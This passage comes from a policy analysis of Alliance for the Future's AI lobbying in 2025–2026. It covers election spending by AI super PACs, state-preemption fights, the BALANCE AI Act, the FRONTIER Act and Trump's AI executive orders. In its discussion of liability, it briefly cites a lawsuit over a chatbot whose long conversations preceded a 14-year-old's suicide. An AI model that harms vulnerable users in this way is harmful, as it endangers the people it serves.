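Bores lost on June 23, 2026, finishing second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had kept a prominent author of AI regulation out of Congress, but Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. After winning, he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores.

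It is also unclear whether the $8.1 million changed the result. Lasher was the favorite, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. Lasher might have won even if Leading the Future had spent nothing, perhaps by a larger margin.

The fight may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, one of SB 1047's sponsors, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin has an interest in saying the attacks backfired, and a little-known state legislator in a crowded race would start low anyway. Still, the attacks brought Bores national attention and gave Public First a reason to spend. Leicht had warned in the spring, in *Failing the Future*, that moderate politicians might see fighting accelerationists as a quick way to get publicity and money.

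Outside support seriously weakens the threat of attack spending. A politician who expects $8 million in attacks and nothing in return has good reason to stay quiet about AI, but may decide to speak up if $19 million in support is also likely. Speaking up is riskier for a state legislator whom Public First has never heard of, since the group cannot support everyone.

### The November midterms

Leading the Future had joined nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Most were less dramatic than the Manhattan primary, and many involved incumbents, who usually win regardless of who supports them.

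It was more cautious in the general election. Stan, citing WIRED, puts its spending there at about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The largest sum was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Sledge had calculated a few days earlier that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

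A simple win rate would flatter a network with this strategy. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how with Fairshake, whose spokesman boasted of a success rate of about 92%. Her count divides the races by how close they were:

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
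| Both kinds | 84 | 92 | 91% |

About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. White found a similar pattern for crypto and AI committees together. The candidates they backed won all the safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

Supporting safe candidates makes sense because they will be in Congress afterward and may remember who helped them. But this is closer to buying access than to making a threat, and Leading the Future had set out to make politicians afraid.

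Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night, and most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described pro-AI committees as struggling to turn spending into victories while Democrats won control of Congress. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

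Leading the Future ended the election cycle with just over $20 million, still probably many times what AFTF has ever had. The federal results also cover only part of the contest over AI law. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported in August that committees on both sides were spending heavily on state races. States have passed most of the laws that AFTF objects to, so a network that fails in Washington could still benefit from its spending in the states.

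### Did the money backfire?

Piper argues that Fairshake's method suits crypto because few voters care about crypto, so a politician who drops a crypto bill to avoid attack loses almost nothing. In her view, Americans are starting to care a great deal about AI, so a politician can gain votes by standing up to the AI industry, and every attack draws more attention to the subject. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in In These Times, applies this criticism to the technology industry's election spending in general.

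Polls give this argument mixed support. In March, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Kovacevich, who leads a trade group with OpenAI as a partner, doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. He has a reason to play down public anger, but the ranking supports him.

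Local data centers are probably different, because they raise worries about electricity bills, water and land. A voter who rejects one may have no view on whether an AI developer should publish a safety plan. Anger over data centers seems to have hurt Leading the Future's candidates, and AFTF's arguments about open-weight models and licensing do not address it.

The crypto results also weaken Piper's explanation. The industry spent $64 million in 2026 to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but this time he won. If few voters cared about crypto even then, the method that worked in 2024 must have failed for another reason. A good year for Democrats is the obvious possibility, and it would also have hurt many of the Republicans Leading the Future backed. Fortune (2026) reported mixed results for both industries in Illinois's House primaries that March, so the trouble affected crypto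 as well as AI and appeared before November.

The spending backfired only if Leading the Future would have done better by not spending at all. The Bores race in Manhattan comes closest to supporting that claim, because the attack brought the network's opponents money, attention and a new sense of purpose. Elsewhere, the evidence shows only that the network got little for what it spent. Election results are also a poor measure of deterrence, since they would not show whether legislators decided against writing an AI bill after watching the Bores race.

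### What a small group can offer

AFTF can't afford to make this kind of threat, but it doesn't need much money to do its own work. The amount Leading the Future spent against Bores could fund a nonprofit with a $500,000 annual budget for 16 years.

AFTF has the advantage of speed. It published its case against SB 1047 in late April 2024, about three months before a16z sent Senator Wiener its formal reply. A company's lawyers, executives and lobbyists all have to approve such a letter. At AFTF, Chau could read an amendment in the morning and post about it that afternoon. But he also made mistakes that a slower process might have caught, such as claiming that developers would go to jail for wrong predictions.

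Technical knowledge should be worth more, because Congress is short of it. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lawmakers relying on industry lobbyists for explanations, partly because think tanks, nonprofits and universities struggle to keep up. Many of those lobbyists are new to the subject. Kovacevich told Bloomberg Government that if you had done technology lobbying, you had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist." Metzger and Verdon had written software and built hardware for years, and could explain to a congressional aide what happens when someone modifies an open-weight model. How often either has done so is not public.

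AFTF is also free to criticize AI companies. In 2025 it told the White House that some of them were seeking regulatory capture. Chamber of Progress would find that harder to say while OpenAI was one of its partners. An aide who distrusts large technology companies might listen to engineers who share that distrust, but the aide would have no way to verify AFTF's independence. After an election in which "Data Center Darline" was an effective insult, an industry donor could do AFTF more damage if hidden than if disclosed.

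AFTF's reach on X seems to have depended heavily on Chau. Verdon still has a large audience there, but he mostly posts for himself and e/acc rather than for AFTF. With Chau gone, AFTF has relied more on coalition letters and a hired lobbyist. These are ordinary lobbying methods in Washington, and larger groups have the advantage in using them.

Leicht suggests a different role for groups like AFTF. He wants accelerationists to fund moderate organizations, separate from Leading the Future, that would offer politicians a real answer to fears about AI. He expects that an acceptable law would need at least a labor policy and some outside oversight. Otherwise, he argues, populists will write the rules when public anger forces Congress to act. AFTF is small enough to change course quickly and has already adopted gentler language about "human centered acceleration." But it has not proposed a labor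 policy or outside oversight, so it does not offer moderate politicians the kind of policy Leicht thinks they need.

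## What came of its push for federal law to override state AI rules?

Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules by early December 2026, almost 21 months after AFTF asked the White House to work towards one. The closest attempt ended in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ten-year ban on enforcing such rules. President Trump has since pressed states through executive orders, but he cannot repeal their laws. The leading bill in Congress would block some state laws and put federal duties on AI developers instead. One of its two lead sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. AFTF spoke up at most stages of this fight, but nothing in the public record shows that it changed any of the results.

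### AFTF's own proposal, the BALANCE AI Act

Alliance for the Future has a model for how Congress should divide power over AI. In its summary of the BALANCE AI Act, the main provisions are these:

1. Federal law would set the rules for developing AI models.
2. States could still protect their residents from misuse of AI.
3. People who use an AI system and benefit from it would be accountable for its output.
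4. Whatever a person creates with AI would count as that person's own speech or expression.

The summary has no date and names no sponsor, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced the bill or endorsed it publicly.

The third and fourth provisions are consistent, since the person who gets the credit also takes the blame. If a restaurant owner publishes a chatbot-written advertisement that falsely accuses a rival of poisoning customers, it is fair to treat the words as the owner's, because the owner chose to publish them. The fourth provision might also give users copyright in what they make with AI. Alliance for the Future had told the White House in 2025 that it would be "unusually disruptive" if most AI-assisted works lost that protection. The US Copyright Office holds that a prompt alone usually involves too little human authorship to qualify.

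The same provisions work badly when the user is the victim. If a chatbot tells a sick person to take a dangerous dose of a drug, it makes little sense to hold the patient responsible. In a Florida lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, which the judge declined to accept at an early stage of the case in May 2025. Under AFTF's approach, a company might argue that the chatbot's words were legally the boy's own. AFTF could avoid this by limiting the rule to output that a user publishes or uses against someone else, but its summary has no such limit.

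The line between development and misuse is also unclear. A state might require companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The state would call this protection against harmful use, but a company may be able to comply only by retraining its model, which looks like development. A court would have to decide whether the law regulated development or use.

### The ten-year moratorium

In its March 2025 submission, AFTF asked for "targeted" federal preemption of state AI laws, especially licensing and liability rules. It thought states could keep handling local concerns in narrower areas. AFTF suggested that if Congress would not override state laws, the federal government could use grants to steer states towards light regulation.

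Two months later, House Republicans went much further, adding a section to their budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The text exempted criminal laws and laws that treated AI like any other technology. The morning after the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the section, AFTF endorsed the ban in *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* and thanked the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie. Metzger's letter to Senate leaders followed on May 28.

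Alliance for the Future's letter to the senators described the ban inaccurately. It said the ban would temporarily prevent "new AI-specific state laws from taking effect," but the ban would also have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they already had. The letter also didn't mention that the ban would have lasted ten years.

Some opponents exaggerated too. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, warned that the ban would block fraud and wrongful-death suits involving any kind of AI. The exemption for general laws would probably have allowed many of those suits. But the memo was right that Congress would have replaced the state laws "with nothing."

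The House passed the whole budget bill by one vote, 215–214. Senate rules limit such bills to fiscal matters, so senators made the moratorium a condition of new federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to a five-year version, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the provision. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the Senate's decision on July 1 a clear rejection of the moratorium. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* attributes the decision to a backlash from state attorneys general of both parties, consumer groups and lawmakers.

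Opposition was less complete than the 99–1 vote suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion in the Senate, voted to delete it once the deal had collapsed. But the result still left AFTF with very little basis for another attempt. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that any future moratorium would need to include some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance.

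Alliance for the Future called the vote "a serious loss" and answered the two most damaging criticisms. It told senators worried about children that states could still have enforced general child-welfare laws. That was true, but it didn't help a state that wanted a law specifically for chatbots that talk to children. It told those who saw the ban as a gift to large technology companies that only large companies can afford to follow fifty sets of rules.

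### Pressure without a statute

AFTF turned next to the executive branch. In August 2025 the Justice Department and the National Economic Council, a White House office, asked the public for examples of state laws that harm the national economy. *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* (2025), submitted on September 15, named two California laws. SB 942 requires companies to offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made by their AI systems. SB 1001 forbids deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

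Neither was a strong example. AFTF wrote that SB 942 covers any provider whose system people can use in California, but the law applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1001 had been in force since 2019, yet AFTF named no company the law had hurt and did not estimate its cost. SB 1001 also punishes people who use bots to deceive, and the BALANCE AI Act is supposed to preserve state laws of that kind.

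That autumn Trump called for "one Federal Standard," and House Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. The White House's AI chief supported them, as did a group of technology companies that Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called a powerful coalition. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

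Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order was close to what AFTF had wanted, but the group doesn't seem to have published a statement about it.

The legal theory behind the lawsuits is weak. The order relies on the same argument AFTF made in its September comment, that a state oversteps when its rules burden business elsewhere. LawAI judged this argument "legally meritless" for the state laws named in an earlier draft of the order, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though California buys nearly all its pork from other states.

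The pressure may still have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a lighter one based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thought the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's governor had wanted to soften the law since he signed it, so the lawsuits were at most part of the reason. Other states kept legislating, and by June they were increasingly defying Trump's warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

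### The coalition letter and the White House framework

On January 28, 2026, AFTF joined a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, in asking Congress to temporarily block certain state AI laws (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). The signers argued that a few states could end up setting rules for the whole country, and that companies would pass compliance costs on to consumers. They did not say how long the pause should last or what Congress should enact in the meantime.

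Alliance for the Future (AFTF) explained its decision in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. Its tone was milder than in 2025, though what it wanted from Congress had changed less. It said the question was "not whether AI should be governed" but how, and acknowledged that states had a "legitimate interest" in acting quickly.

On March 20 the White House published its National Policy Framework, a four-page outline of what it wanted Congress to pass. According to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, as well as control over where companies build data centers and how state agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalize developers when other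 people used their models to break the law.

Alliance for the Future praised the framework the same day and promised to help move it through Congress. Like the group's own proposal, the framework separates development from use and protects developers from blame for other people's crimes. The White House went further than AFTF's summary by also restricting state rules on lawful use.

The framework pleased some people outside the accelerationist camp. A skeptical post on LessWrong, *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, welcomed its admission that Congress has to make policy itself if it stops states from doing so. But the framework was only a White House outline, and Congress still had to write a bill.

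### The bill that made preemption expensive

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had earlier rejected licensing, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how the models are used. AFTF had proposed almost the same division between development and use.

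The draft also contained federal rules that AFTF had spent two years opposing. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them and submit to outside audits. A LawAI commentator who works on AI safety described a trade in which Obernolte accepted serious federal rules and Trahan accepted broad preemption. More than 200 state legislators objected within weeks. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them.

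The two sponsors narrowed the plan into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the duties grow with the size of the company:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents and publish a transparency report for each new model.
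- A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI must publish a safety plan, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed outside organization to keep checking its safety work.

The secretary of commerce could suspend work for up to 90 days at a time on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day. A month-long violation could therefore cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

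In return, states could not put new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary also lists two existing laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among the targets.

AFTF would have to concede a lot to accept this, because the FRONTIER Act would penalize developers who break its safety rules. The group's concern for small companies is easier to satisfy, because a startup that had spent less than $1 billion on AI would have few duties. But the bill might also fail to cover dangerous models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below its computing threshold, which officials could raise but not lower.

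| Proposal | What states could not do | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| BALANCE AI Act (undated) | Set their own rules for AI development | Not specified in AFTF's summary |
| House moratorium (May 2025) | Enforce most AI-specific laws for ten years | Nothing new |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Regulate development, unduly burden lawful use or penalize developers for other people's crimes | Follow some new rules, such as age checks |
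| Draft Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Regulate development specifically, for three years | Publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits, if large |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Much the same, and obey emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Have weaker rules than the federal ones on those subjects | Meet the federal rules and any stricter state ones |

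The plan in the last row would defeat much of AFTF's purpose. On November 19, after Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan published a revised plan for "floor preemption." Broadband Breakfast explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A company could then face one national minimum and up to fifty different additions to it.

By early December the FRONTIER Act had not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the incoming majority thinks AI's rapid development requires action. Trump could still veto a bill he considers too strict, so preemption probably needs support from both parties, as Jung (2026) argued in June in *Compromise Necessary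 but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

### One rule or fifty?

The best argument for a single national rule is that some laws conflict. At a panel discussion on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said some online safety laws tell companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He warned that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

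Laws that merely differ are a smaller problem. A company that can satisfy ten states by following the strictest one has only one rule to learn. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar enough that a developer can do much of the work for both at once. AFTF's count of more than a thousand pending state bills is a poor measure of costs, because most bills never become law, and many that pass overlap or cover unrelated subjects.

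In September 2025, AFTF complained that companies usually adopt California's rules nationwide because separate versions of a product are impractical. If so, companies face something closer to one standard than to fifty. AFTF can still object that people in Ohio never voted for California's legislators. That is a reasonable concern about democracy, but it is separate from the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws.

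Opponents of preemption usually object first that no federal law would replace the state laws it blocks. The coalition AFTF joined replied that a pause on state laws would give Congress time to write one. But a pause would also remove some of the pressure to write it, because companies that are happy with no rules would have little reason to bargain. A short pause would remove less of that pressure, since companies would know that state laws could return.

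Even a short freeze on state AI laws may be risky while Congress waits, because the technology changes so quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." METR found in November that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years, though the pace may not last.

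Fiefia would let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This division is sensible, because an AI catastrophe would not stop at a state border, whereas a state can see whether chatbots are harming its children. The libertarian Cato Institute prefers to leave decisions about child safety to parents, and argues that some state child-safety laws push companies into monitoring their users. That may be a good objection to particular laws, but it would apply equally to a federal law with the same effect.

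Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, suggested that Congress copy the strongest state protections into a national law. Courts would then set aside a state law only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. This might give Schruers his consistent standard, but it would bring far more regulation than AFTF wants.

### Who carried accelerationist ideas into the White House?

Investors and officials with direct access to Trump did far more than AFTF to bring these ideas into his administration. Marc Andreessen helped with the presidential transition. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to become a senior adviser on AI policy. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. AFTF sent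 its advice to the White House a month later.

That advice was one of more than 10,000 public comments on the national AI plan. The plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. AFTF had suggested both. But better-connected companies also wanted support for open models and relief from state laws, so the overlap is poor evidence that officials were following AFTF.

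AFTF's September 2025 comment is a somewhat better candidate for having influenced policy. AFTF asked the Justice Department to prioritize cases against state rules that force companies to redesign products nationwide, and Trump created his litigation task force three months later. AFTF also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set rules that would override state ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal law can override a state law like Colorado's.

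It is doubtful that this was AFTF's influence. The administration was already looking for state laws to challenge when it asked for comments. And AFTF wanted the FTC to set a national standard for labeling AI content, but the FTC's statement was about the accuracy of AI output. No government document is known to credit AFTF or borrow its wording. AFTF's most distinctive idea, that AI output is the user's own speech, is not among the preemption terms listed by the National Governors Association.

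Prominent technology executives appear to have real access to Trump. In May 2026, he called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI at the last minute, reportedly after some of them objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the earlier draft sought 90 days of early access to new models and the final version asked for 30.

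### Did accelerationists get a "decel president"?

Trump signed the reduced version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It requires a good deal of federal agencies but nothing of AI developers. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models."
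2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, and it directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. AFTF had been asking for both since 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline to take part.

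Even so, a president whom accelerationists had supported was now asking to inspect AI models before their release. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* described him with the accelerationists' own slang for someone who wants to slow technology down. The outlet traced their hopes to Andreessen's manifesto and the Jezos account, and blamed effective accelerationists for their own defeat.

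The order is weak support for that headline because it places so few demands on developers. The Congressional Research Service mentions a case that supports it better, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. AFTF had always opposed this kind of direct government restriction based on a model's capabilities.

Trump's own statements, however, suggest that he does not want to slow AI down. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reports that in September he called fears of a superintelligence that threatens human existence a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown. At the end of that month, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, describes Vance praising cooperation with the companies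 as an alternative to regulating them.

"Decel" is therefore too strong. Leicht's judgment in the spring, that accelerationists had fought to a draw at home, with neither a moratorium nor substantial regulation, is closer to the truth. But by the autumn they could no longer assume that the administration would leave AI models alone. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his new "Super Intelligence Force," with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions," so accelerationists now had to win arguments inside the administration as well as in Congress.
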